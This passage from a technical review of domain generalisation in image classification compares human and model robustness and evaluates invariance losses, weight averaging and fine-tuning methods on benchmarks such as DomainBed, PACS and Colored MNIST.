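| Geometric shapes: circles, squares and stars cover the image | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Stickers: patches of other photographs cover the image | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 7.0 |

The best model beat the average person on every distortion. It also beat the best person by a wide margin on the last three, but the first three were closer to ties. Judging by the experiment's design, each person saw about 300 images per distortion, so an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about three points. People still did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

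The best single model across all six, a very large vision transformer from the EVA family, averaged 67.5 per cent, against 55.2 for the best human scores and 47.0 for the average person. Two multimodal chat models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 54.1 and 50.2 per cent. ResNet-50, the backbone used in much domain-generalisation research, averaged 19.9 per cent, less than half the average person's score, so the old belief that people outperform machines still holds for this model.

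Two checks suggest that the distortions were unfamiliar. LAION-C images were further from ordinary LAION images than ImageNet-C images were, as measured in a CLIP network's features. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large vision transformer on the distortions, its accuracy on images distorted with vertical lines rose from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent. The distorted images still contained enough information to identify the object, but the model had evidently not learned to use it in pretraining.

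High accuracy did not always come from recognising the object. The stickers hide between 66 and 92 per cent of it, depending on the strength of the distortion, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use the background that remains visible. The background helps here because the stickers do not change its relation to the label, so a boat is still surrounded by water. Relying on the background would make errors more likely on camera-trap images from a new location.

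Error consistency (κ) between models and people stayed below about 0.45, in the same range as for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that recent models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. That is probably right overall, but κ can't show it on every distortion. On the luminance checkerboard, a model with 98.6 per cent accuracy and a person with 53.1 per cent can't reach a κ above about 0.03, whichever images the model gets wrong.

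### Ordering images by human difficulty

Averages over several strengths also mix easy images with hopeless ones. A given amount of blur and a given loss of contrast have no common unit, so researchers have had no principled way to match them. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use human accuracy as the unit. They convert each accuracy a into its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent, and then calculate

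$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{d}-\bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

where the first two terms are people's mean logits on distorted and undistorted images, and s_ud is the standard deviation on undistorted ones. On undistorted images the mean is 2.14, or about 89 per cent correct, and the standard deviation is 0.28. A distortion that reduces people to 50 per cent, a logit of zero, therefore scores about −7.6, whether it is blur, noise or anything else.

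The scores for 14 of the 17 image sets from 2021 fall into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. They leave out the extreme group because people do no better than guessing on it, so there is no human error pattern to match. They then compare 31 models with people on two measures, error consistency and misclassification agreement. Misclassification agreement is how often two observers give the same wrong answer on images that both get wrong.

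On undistorted or lightly distorted images, models are typically more accurate than people. On harder images, the result depends on the distortion, and people often do better under heavy blur. The ranking of models by how human-like their errors are also changes as images get harder. In the near group, vision-language models and convolutional networks make more human-like errors than vision transformers do. In the far group, vision transformers catch up with vision-language models, and convolutional networks fall behind, with a κ close to zero under heavy blur and noise. In both groups, every model agrees with people much less than people agree with each other.

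The ranking of model families is less certain than that last finding. Only four people saw each condition, and the vision-language models had far more training data than most of the others, so the effects of data and architecture are hard to separate. The "vision transformer" group also includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network.

### Current multimodal models

The broadest recent test covers only silhouettes, one of the shifts on which people outperformed models in 2021. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 80 silhouettes to 45 models, including 23 closed commercial systems such as GPT-5-Nano and Claude Opus 4.6, and compared their answers with those of ten people from an earlier experiment. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of these, all closed systems and led by Claude Opus 4.6, also agreed with people about as closely as people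 agreed with one another. The other thirty had a median agreement with people of 78 per cent of that level.

Accuracy was a weak predictor of how closely a model's errors matched people's. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, was more accurate than people but shared little of their error pattern, while CLIP matched human accuracy and came close to human error consistency. With only 80 images, however, the intervals are wide, and a larger test could overturn the claim that a model is as human as another person. The comparison also favoured the models. People saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second, while the smaller image networks used a simple classifier already fitted to other silhouettes. The human data have been public for years, so some of the commercial systems may have been trained on the images.

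*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares human and machine descriptions of whole scenes and reports that only one type of error is still significant in multimodal language models: they sometimes rely on different regions of the image than people do.

People no longer have an advantage over models on silhouettes. They probably still do on heavily blurred images, at least over the 31 models that Xu and colleagues tested, which did not include the newest commercial systems. Neither LAION-C nor the silhouette test provides a new comparison for sketches, edge drawings or conflict images. None of these experiments tested people on PACS, TerraIncognita or the other DomainBed datasets, so they do not show whether people lead on those benchmarks, or by how much.

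### Images that only the model can read

Researchers can also build images on which a model beats people by almost any margin. A classic adversarial example is an image with a change too small for people to notice that makes a network give the wrong answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) does the reverse, making large, visible changes that leave the network's correct answer in place. The method repeatedly adjusts the pixels to lower the network's loss on the correct label, and pushes the image back out whenever it comes within a set distance of the original. The result looks like coloured noise, but a ResNet-18 still labels it correctly with almost full confidence.

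The network's accuracy on these images is 100 per cent by design, because Borji keeps only those that it gets right. Human accuracy fell from 85 per cent on the clean pictures, which are tiny photographs in ten classes, to 8 per cent at the largest distance. Only five people took part, and only 12 of their 260 judgements were at the largest distance, where the 95 per cent interval for accuracy runs from 0 to 25 per cent. They answered "cannot tell" 83 per cent of the time at that distance, and forced guesses would have added about eight points to their score. Even so, the drop is far too large to be due to sampling error.

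It is weak evidence of superior machine vision because the pixel changes are tailored to one network. A second network, VGG-11, recognised 48.5 per cent of the most distorted images. When Borji repeated the procedure with larger ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-152, a second network's accuracy fell to zero at the largest distance. The first network was still using information in those pictures that the second could not use to recognise the object.

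## Do losses that enforce agreement between training domains help?

These losses help very little on the standard image benchmarks. In the main controlled comparison, none raised average accuracy over ERM by more than a point, and some lowered it. They can do much better on artificial tasks with one misleading feature, although the best-known success relied on target images to choose the settings.

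All of them treat a feature as suspect if its value as a predictor changes from one source domain to the next. Most add a penalty for such changes to the ERM loss:

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{S}\sum_{d=1}^{S}R_d(f)+\lambda\,\Omega(f)$$

The risk R_d(f) is the average loss of the predictor f on source domain d. The penalty Ω measures how far the S source domains disagree, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The designs differ in whether the features, the best classifier, the risks or the gradients must agree across domains.

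### Colored MNIST in numbers

Colored MNIST is a convenient test for these designs because both the misleading feature and the best achievable accuracy are known. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built it from handwritten digits. They put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, and then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Finally they coloured each digit red or green, so that the colour matched the label in 90 per cent of images in one source domain, 80 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the target. Two simple rules would have the following accuracies:

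| Rule | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Follow the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Because of the flipped labels, no rule based on the digit alone can exceed 75 per cent accuracy. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in both training domains, and a method that only minimises training loss will use it.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, calculate exactly what ERM learns in a simplified version. They reduce each image to two numbers, one for the digit's class and one for the colour. Both numbers and the label are either +1 or −1, and the loss is ½(f − y)². When digit and colour indicate the same class, the ERM solution outputs 0.89 in favour of that class. When they conflict, it outputs 0.31 in favour of the class the colour indicates. Its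 decisions therefore always follow the colour, and 90 per cent of them are wrong in the target domain.

If a predictor uses only the digit, it outputs 0.5 towards the digit's class, because the label agrees with the digit 75 per cent of the time. Its loss is 0.375 in all three domains. ERM's loss is lower in the source domains, at 0.17 and 0.27, but rises to 0.985 in the target domain, where always outputting zero would give a loss of 0.5.

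### Matching the features

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares summary statistics of the backbone's features. If μ_d is the mean of the features in domain d and C_d is their covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of features varies together, the penalty is

$$\Omega_{\text{CORAL}}=\sum_{i<j}\Big(\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2+\lVert C_i-C_j\rVert_F^2\Big)$$

The second term adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. (The original method matched only covariances, and DomainBed's version also matches means.)

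A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) can detect differences that means and covariances miss. It adds a second classifier c, which tries to tell from the features which domain an image came from. Training adjusts c to do this well and adjusts the backbone φ to make it impossible:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \max_{c}\ \frac{1}{S}\sum_{d=1}^{S}R_d(w\circ\phi)-\lambda\,L_{\text{dom}}(c\circ\phi)$$

Here w is the final layer, which predicts the label, and L_dom is the domain classifier's loss. If the best possible domain classifier does no better than chance, the features have the same distribution in every domain.

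CORAL and DANN both assume that useful features have the same distribution in every domain, which is false when class frequencies differ. Suppose coyotes appear in 50 per cent of one camera's pictures and 10 per cent of another's. A perfect coyote feature, equal to 1 for a coyote and 0 otherwise, has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 at the first camera, and a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09 at the second. CORAL penalises the feature for this difference, and DANN's domain classifier can use it to tell the cameras apart. C-DANN, a variant of DANN, avoids the problem by comparing domains one class at a time.

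On Colored MNIST, neither CORAL nor DANN penalises a feature that encodes only colour, because about half the digits are red in every domain and the feature's distribution already matches across domains. C-DANN could detect the feature, because within one class the usual colour makes up 90 per cent of images in one source domain and 80 per cent in the other.

### One classifier that is optimal in every domain

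Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) constrains the relation between features and labels, and leaves the frequency of the features free. Arjovsky and colleagues look for features φ on which a single classifier w is the best possible choice in every source domain at once:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_{d=1}^{S}R_d(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_d(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } d$$

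Colour does not meet this condition, because the best output for a red digit depends on how reliable the colour is, and that reliability differs between the sources. The digit itself does meet it, since the label agrees with the digit 75 per cent of the time in both sources.

Checking the condition exactly would require a separate optimisation for each domain at every training step. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the classifier with a single number w, fixed at 1, that multiplies the network's output:

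$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{d=1}^{S}\Big(R_d(\phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R_d(w\cdot\phi)\big\rVert^2\Big)$$

The gradient in the IRMv1 penalty shows whether larger or smaller outputs would lower the loss in each training domain. For the ERM solution on the simplified Colored MNIST, the best multiplier for the outputs is 1.07 in the first domain and 0.92 in the second, and the gradients are −0.042 and +0.042. These cancel when ERM adds the domains together, but IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding, so both increase the penalty.

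λ also has to be large because the squared gradients for the ERM solution add up to only 0.0036, while its combined source loss is 0.44, compared with 0.75 for the digit-only predictor. The digit-only predictor therefore has a lower IRMv1 loss than the ERM solution only if λ exceeds about 87. In the original experiment, which used real images, the λ selected by hyperparameter search was about 91,000, according to *Fishr* (2021).

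### Risks and gradients

V-REx, or variance risk extrapolation, penalises differences in how well the model does in each domain:

$$\Omega_{\text{V-REx}}=\operatorname{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_S(f)\big)$$

On Colored MNIST, this penalises the ERM solution, whose risks are 0.17 and 0.27, but not the digit-only predictor. V-REx assumes that the domains are equally hard. If one camera takes blurred pictures, training can reduce the penalty by making the model worse on the sharp ones.

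GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{d}\ R_d(f)$$

In practice, GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever domain currently has the highest loss. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, its solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the domains' risks. It therefore suits a target that resembles a mixture of the sources. It can't make a model ignore colour in Colored MNIST, because even with all the weight on the second source, colour would still predict 80 per cent of the labels and the digit only 75. When reweighting does work against a spurious correlation, as with the coloured ellipses, the groups separate images that fit the correlation from images that break it, which whole domains rarely do.

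Fish and Fishr look at gradients, the directions in which each domain's loss would change the network's weights. Fish rewards gradients that point the same way:

$$\Omega_{\text{Fish}}=-\frac{2}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i<j}g_i\cdot g_j$$

where g_d is the gradient of R_d. If two gradients have a positive product, a small training step along either one lowers the loss in both domains. At the ERM solution for Colored MNIST, the gradients for the output multiplier have opposite signs, so their product is negative and the penalty rises.

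Fishr works with the variation of gradients within each domain. Every image has its own gradient, and v_d lists how much these gradients vary across the images of domain d, for each weight of the final layer. The penalty is the average squared distance of these lists from their mean:

$$\Omega_{\text{Fishr}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{d=1}^{S}\lVert v_d-\bar v\rVert^2$$

Images that the network gets badly wrong have large gradients, so a cue that misleads it more often in one source than in another tends to make the gradient variance differ between them. A source with noisier labels would also raise the penalty, as with V-REx.

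### Objections to IRM, and the replies

IRM has drawn the most theoretical criticism, partly because it came with the most ambitious claim, that its features would stay reliable far outside the range of the source domains. One problem is how many source domains it needs. With only one, IRM is the same as ERM, because the ERM solution is already optimal there. Each extra domain adds a constraint. If a linear model has more misleading features than source domains, some combination of those features can usually satisfy every constraint and still lower the source loss, so the IRM objective favours using it as much as the ERM objective does.

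Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee has a similar limit. For linear models with d features, of which the representation keeps r independent combinations, it requires more than d − r + d/r suitably different training domains. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, and discarding 100 of them would require 102 domains, whereas PACS has three for each target. This number is sufficient but may not be necessary, and two domains were often enough in their experiments. They had no equivalent proof for nonlinear networks. Requiring agreement across more domains also provably discards information.

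Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) constructed a nonlinear case in which, according to Kamath and colleagues, a predictor almost minimises the IRMv1 objective and nearly matches IRM in the source domains, but does no better than ERM in target domains far from them. The source domains barely overlap, so the predictor can in effect memorise them.

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which arises with just two cues. They flipped only 10 per cent of the labels, so that the digit became the better cue, and let the colour match the label in 80 and 75 per cent of the source images and 10 per cent of the target images. The squared losses are:

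| Predictor | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Digit only, the solution of exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 as λ grows without limit | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does because its penalty tests only whether the outputs are too large or too small overall. In the first source, the IRMv1 solution outputs 0.96 when digit and colour agree, where 0.95 would be right, and 0.29 when they conflict, where 0.38 would be right. These errors cancel, so the penalty is zero. It is also zero in every other domain of this family, and adding any number of sources in which the colour matches the label more than 72 per cent of the time would not change the solution.

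The harm in this example is limited to the predictors' confidence. All three still predict the label that the digit indicates, so all are 90 per cent accurate in the target domain. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on this version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same target loss. IRMv1 did worse only when the network processed digit and colour separately.

Sampling noise may matter more in practice. In one calculation, Kamath and colleagues shifted the flip rates and colour match rates of three sources by at most half a percentage point, about the shift a finite sample might produce. The only predictor that then satisfied IRMv1's constraint exactly was a constant zero. A finite λ allows small violations, but the right value is hard to find without target data.

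Ahuja and colleagues answer part of this in defence of IRM in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020). They allow the constraint to hold approximately and calculate how many samples IRM then needs. They also argue that IRM can beat ERM only if the sources overlap substantially. That deals with Rosenfeld's example, but it also suggests that IRM is poorly suited to PACS, because photographs and pencil sketches hardly overlap. The paper's experiments separate different kinds of shift, including one in which the relation between image and label is the same in every domain. In that case an ideal ERM solution is already invariant, so IRM has nothing to correct.

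Other methods replace IRMv1's linear test. The one in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) comes close, on coloured images of this kind, to the accuracy of a network trained without spurious colour. This result supports the principle behind IRM, but the task was designed around that principle.

### The DomainBed test

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared these losses under equal conditions in the first release of DomainBed. They tested nine methods with 20 random hyperparameter settings per method and target domain, which took 45,900 training runs. The table gives target accuracy in per cent for ERM and four of the losses, with settings chosen on source images. The last column also includes Rotated MNIST, on which every method scored about 98.

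| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 78.7 | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 |
| GroupDRO | 52.0 | 77.2 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 65.5 |

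CORAL had the highest average of all nine methods, 0.2 points above ERM. The other four, which included C-DANN and a method that blends images from different domains, averaged between 66.1 and 67.1. No method beat ERM's average by more than a point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. Gains and losses were larger on single datasets. DANN beat ERM by 1.3 points on VLCS, but on DomainNet IRM fell 5.5 points below ERM and GroupDRO fell 7.5 points below, perhaps because GroupDRO gives too much weight to sources on which every model does badly.

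IRM's penalty does help on its own test, despite the scores in the Colored MNIST column, but only if someone knows how to set it. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on target images instead of source images, IRM scored 70.2 per cent and ERM 58.5, averaged over all three domains as targets. Networks that follow colour get the best accuracy on source images, so choosing settings by source accuracy favours them. Arjovsky and colleagues had avoided this by choosing the IRM network with the best worst-case accuracy over all three domains, including the target, but they set ERM's training options arbitrarily, as Kamath and colleagues point out. When Kamath and colleagues removed this advantage by drawing settings at random for both methods, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower target loss than ERM. However, the network that did best on the sources did worse in the target than one that always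 outputs zero.

On the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, IRM averaged 1.8 points below ERM even when settings were chosen on the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say the likely reason is that the domain in those datasets changes how the images look but probably not the correct answer. A dog has the same label in a photograph and a sketch, so there may be no cue that reverses between domains for a penalty to detect.

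The result also reflects a strong baseline. Their ERM scored 85.7 per cent on PACS, compared with 84.5 per cent for the best earlier result they list for any method. They suspect that the larger ResNet-50 backbone, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning explain most of the gain, and they accept that competing methods might benefit from the same changes. Later work has added other improvements that leave the loss unchanged, such as averaging a network's weights over training.

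The nine methods did not include V-REx, Fish or Fishr, and the one-point limit does not hold for every kind of data. Dong and colleagues tested methods for combined video, sound, text and sensor signals. They describe the gains over tuned ERM as marginal, but some gains in their tables are larger. On mechanical fault diagnosis, the best method reached 78.2 per cent and ERM 69.9. JAT, a relative of DANN that also trains against a domain classifier, beat ERM's average in every combination of dataset and signals, by between 0.5 and 4.1 points. Both results come from settings chosen on source data. However, many of these methods also change how the signals combine, so the gains may not come from agreement between domains.

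### How much the baseline moves

If methods differ by less than a point, differences between two runs of the same method become important. Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, retrained ERM and twelve published alternatives with a ResNet-50 on four DomainBed datasets. Their results for ERM and CORAL differ noticeably from those of the first release:

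| Method and run | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, first release | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 69.5 |
| ERM, 2026 rerun | 74.5 | 84.1 | 67.1 | 49.0 | 68.7 |
| CORAL, first release | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 69.7 |
| CORAL, 2026 rerun | 75.6 | 82.9 | 67.3 | 41.6 | 66.9 |

ERM gained 1.8 points on TerraIncognita and lost 2.9 on VLCS. CORAL lost 4.8 on TerraIncognita, which turned its average lead of 0.2 points over ERM into a deficit of 1.8. Chance alone is unlikely to explain changes this large, because the reported errors are mostly around half a point to a point. The training recipe is probably responsible, since Chen and Seghouane used one fixed set of options for each backbone, including dropout and label smoothing settings, whereas DomainBed searched over 20 sets.

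A new method compared with a copied ERM score could therefore appear two or three points better or worse even if its loss had no effect. Chen and Seghouane avoid this by rerunning every method with the same recipe. In their results, only two of the twelve alternatives beat ERM's average: C-DANN, by 0.2 points, and RDM, which matches the distribution of risks across domains, by 0.7. IB-IRM, which builds on IRM, scored 3.9 points below ERM.

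Their own method, CPCNet, relaxes CORAL's constraint. It pushes the features of all sources to vary along the same directions, but lets the amount of variation along each direction differ between sources. It averaged 69.5 per cent, 0.8 points above ERM, gaining 2.2 points on OfficeHome and losing 1.6 on TerraIncognita. CPCNet also adds small network modules that rescale the features, so the gain isn't due to the loss alone. They describe the improvements over existing methods as relatively modest in some settings.

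### When no single classifier is best

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical account of why ERM is so hard to beat on these benchmarks and where it should lose. It distinguishes datasets such as PACS, where one classifier can be right in every domain, from cases of posterior drift, where the best answer for the same input changes with the domain, as when two people rate the same sentence differently.

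In the second situation, they prove that pooled ERM is suboptimal if the model can instead receive some information about the domain at test time, such as a description of it or a sample of its unlabelled inputs. Let γ be the smallest gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best labels once that information is known. Let ε be the chance that two independent draws of the domain information, for the same input, lead to different best answers. The lowest achievable error rates then satisfy

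$$R^*_{\text{pool}}-R^*_{\text{informed}}\ \geq\ \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, for example, ignoring the domain costs at least five percentage points of accuracy.

Losses that enforce agreement can't close this gap, because they also produce one classifier for all domains. On a text task in which annotators often disagreed, CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO scored 48.1 to 49.1 per cent, and pooled ERM scored 49.1. A model given a profile of each annotator scored 90.5 per cent.

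Colored MNIST shows the same limit. The invariant classifier is 75 per cent accurate in the target, but one that reversed the colour rule there would be 90 per cent accurate. The reversal is detectable even without labels, because digit and colour indicate the same class in 70 and 65 per cent of images in the two sources but only 30 per cent in the target. But a network trained on two sources in which colour is a good guide would not learn how to respond to that signal, and using a batch of target images goes beyond domain generalisation as most vision researchers define it.

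On PACS, where the theory predicts little benefit, Zhu and colleagues gave the classifier a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch". Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.6 points with small pretrained vision transformers and by 0 to 0.8 with large ones. These small gains fit the prediction, but they do not prove that ERM is the best possible method on PACS. The theory compares the best achievable classifiers over a whole population of domains, and training on three styles may produce a classifier far from the best one for a fourth.

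### A gain with a frozen backbone

The losses above each enforce one kind of agreement, chosen in advance. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) instead uses the data to choose which kind to enforce. Its method, SaCRL, measures how badly the features violate three conditions: that the features have the same distribution in every domain, that they have the same distribution across domains within each class, and that the label depends on them in the same way in every domain. The penalty concentrates on whichever condition is violated least. SaCRL averages the prediction loss over the worst half of the source domains.

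They tested it with a frozen ResNet-18, training only a small network on top of its fixed features:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| VLCS | 74.3 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 78.7 |
| OfficeHome | 56.5 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 59.6 |

SaCRL beats ERM by 2.1 to 4.4 points, well above any gain in DomainBed's averages. However, Behnam and Wang chose SaCRL's penalty weight from four values by accuracy on the target, an advantage over ERM, which has no such weight to tune. The ERM baseline is also weak, since its 62.2 per cent on PACS is more than 20 points below its score in DomainBed, where ERM trained all the weights of a larger ResNet-50.

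SaCRL lost its advantage when Behnam and Wang trained the whole ResNet-18, scoring 95.0 per cent against 95.1 for ERM and 95.2 for IRM. They tested this on only one PACS target, photographs, where SaCRL had led by just 0.8 points with the frozen backbone. They suggest that the network was already near its maximum accuracy there because its ImageNet pretraining used photographs. It is still unclear whether the larger frozen-backbone gains on sketches (2.9 points) and on VLCS would persist under full training.

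Two other results bear on whether agreement is the right goal. On Colored MNIST, SaCRL reached 45.2 per cent accuracy in the target domain, above ERM's 27.2 but below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. On PACS, a statistical test rejected all three agreement conditions for every choice of target. None held exactly in the features SaCRL had learned, even though it had trained them to satisfy whichever condition was closest.

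## Do flatter minima and protected pretrained features help more?

Methods that seek flatter minima or protect pretrained features help more than agreement losses on the standard benchmarks. With an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, the better ones raise average OOD accuracy by 1.7 to 3.6 points over ERM, whereas no agreement loss in DomainBed's main comparison gained more than a point. With backbones pretrained on captioned web images, some reported gains exceed 12 points, partly because the baseline is weak.

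### Flat and sharp minima

Many settings of a network's weights give a low source loss. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little, and sharp if it rises steeply. The case for flat minima is that a new domain changes the loss surface, so weights that were best for the sources will be slightly off for the target.

In an invented example, a network has a single weight w, and its source loss has two minima. The loss is 0.10 + 8(w − 1)² near w = 1 and 0.12 + 0.5(w − 4)² near w = 4. In the target domain, both curves keep their shape but shift right by 0.3.

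| | Sharp minimum (w = 1) | Flat minimum (w = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Source loss | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Target loss | 0.82 | 0.165 |
| Highest source loss within 0.2 of the minimum | 0.42 | 0.14 |

ERM selects the sharp minimum because its source loss is slightly lower, but its target loss is higher than the flat minimum's. The example assumes that a new domain only shifts the minima sideways. If a network relies on a spurious correlation, its loss in the target could rise across the whole minimum, however flat it is.

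### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights θ:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Searching the whole neighbourhood would be too expensive, so SAM takes a single step uphill instead:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ along the gradient, to where the loss is higher.
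3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the gradient from step 3.

The loss at the uphill point is the perturbed loss, L_p. In the example, with ρ = 0.2, it is 0.42 for the sharp minimum and 0.14 for the flat one, so SAM selects the flat one. But *Sharpness-Aware Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a low perturbed loss does not guarantee flatness. If the loss at the flat minimum were 0.50, its perturbed loss would be 0.52 and SAM would select the sharp one. The gap h = L_p − L measures flatness better. It is 0.32 for the sharp minimum and 0.02 for the flat one, regardless of the loss at each minimum.

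A small gap alone isn't enough either, since a flat region can have a high loss. Their method, SAGM, therefore aims to lower the loss, the perturbed loss and the gap together:

$$\min_{\theta}\ L(\theta)+L_p\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L(\theta)\big)\ \approx\ \min_{\theta}\ L(\theta)+L_p(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla L_p(\theta)\cdot\nabla L(\theta)$$

The last term favours weights at which the ordinary gradient and the uphill gradient point the same way, so one step can reduce both losses. Fish uses a similar product, but between the gradients of different domains. SAGM compares gradients at two points on the pooled loss and needs no domain labels.

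With a ResNet-50, ERM averaged 63.9 per cent across the five standard datasets, SAM 64.5 and SAGM 66.1. Minimising L + L_p without the alignment term gave 64.8, so that term accounts for more than half of SAGM's gain over ERM. SAM's effect varied widely between datasets. It scored 3.1 points above ERM on OfficeHome and 2.8 points below it on TerraIncognita.

### Averaging weights along a training run

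Weight averaging is meant to find weights near the middle of a low-loss region. It changes the training procedure but not the loss, so it counts as loss redesign only in a loose sense.

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, average the weights over a stretch of ordinary fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune with a constant learning rate, and keep measuring the loss on held-back source images.
2. Start averaging when this validation loss first fails to improve over three measurements.
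3. Add the weights from every training step to the average.
4. Stop when the validation loss has stayed at least 30 per cent above its starting level for six measurements (20 per cent for VLCS).
5. Use the averaged weights to classify target images.

In the example's flat valley, training might bounce between w = 3.2 and w = 4.8. Both points have a source loss of 0.44, so we can't choose between them by validating on source images, but their target losses are 0.725 and 0.245. Their average, w = 4, has a target loss of 0.165, lower than either.

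SWAD averaged 66.9 per cent with a ResNet-50. Cha and colleagues report a gain of 3.6 points over ERM, using DomainBed's published ERM score of 63.3. However, they trained three times as long on DomainNet, which by itself raised ERM's score there from 40.9 to 44.0 per cent. The gain over their own rerun of ERM, which scored 64.2, is 2.7 points. Adding CORAL's penalty, which encourages agreement between domains, raised SWAD's average only to 67.3.

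Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, drop the search for a start and an end. Their method, usually called model parameter averaging (MPA), starts shortly after fine-tuning begins, at step t₀, and keeps a plain running mean:

$$\hat\theta_t=\frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{s=t_0}^{t}\theta_s$$

They measure validation accuracy with the averaged weights and keep the best version. MPA scored 66.5 per cent, against 64.0 for ERM in their own runs.

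Averaging weights also made it easier to choose when to stop training. During a single ERM run on TerraIncognita, target accuracy fluctuated while source accuracy barely changed. With location L100 as the target, the rank correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.21 for ordinary weights and 0.90 for averaged ones. With L46 as the target, it rose from 0.03 to 0.52, so source accuracy was still only a rough guide there.

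### How fine-tuning distorts good features

A pretrained network usually gets a new final layer for each task, with random or zero weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, show how this can damage the features underneath. They analyse a two-layer linear network with output vᵀBx, where B extracts the features and v is the final layer. For a squared loss, the gradient for B is

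$$\nabla_B L=2\sum_i\big(v^\top Bx_i-y_i\big)\,v\,x_i^\top$$

Every term contains a source input x_i, so training changes B only along directions spanned by the source inputs. Features along other directions stay the same, while the final layer adapts to the changed features.

A small example shows the effect. The input is a pair (x₁, x₂) and the correct output is their sum. The pretrained feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with both weights at 1, which is perfect, and the final layer multiplies it by v. In the source data x₂ is always zero. With very small training steps, the results are:

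| What training changes | v | b₁ | b₂ | Output for (1, 0), source | Output for (0, 1), target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything, v starting at 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Everything, v starting at 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 2.85 |
| Final layer first, then everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four networks are perfect on the source. The second and third are wrong on the target because b₁ made part of the correction that v should have made. In the last row, v is already right when the second stage starts, so the error is zero and training changes no parameters.

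Linear probing trains only the final layer, and LP-FT follows it with full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues compared both with ordinary fine-tuning on ten distribution shifts, using strong pretrained networks, including CLIP. Average OOD accuracy was 59.3 per cent for fine-tuning, 66.2 for linear probing and 68.9 for LP-FT. On new images from the source distributions, fine-tuning reached 85.1 per cent, linear probing 82.9 and LP-FT 85.7. Out of distribution, fine-tuning beat linear probing only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were designed to replicate the training data closely.

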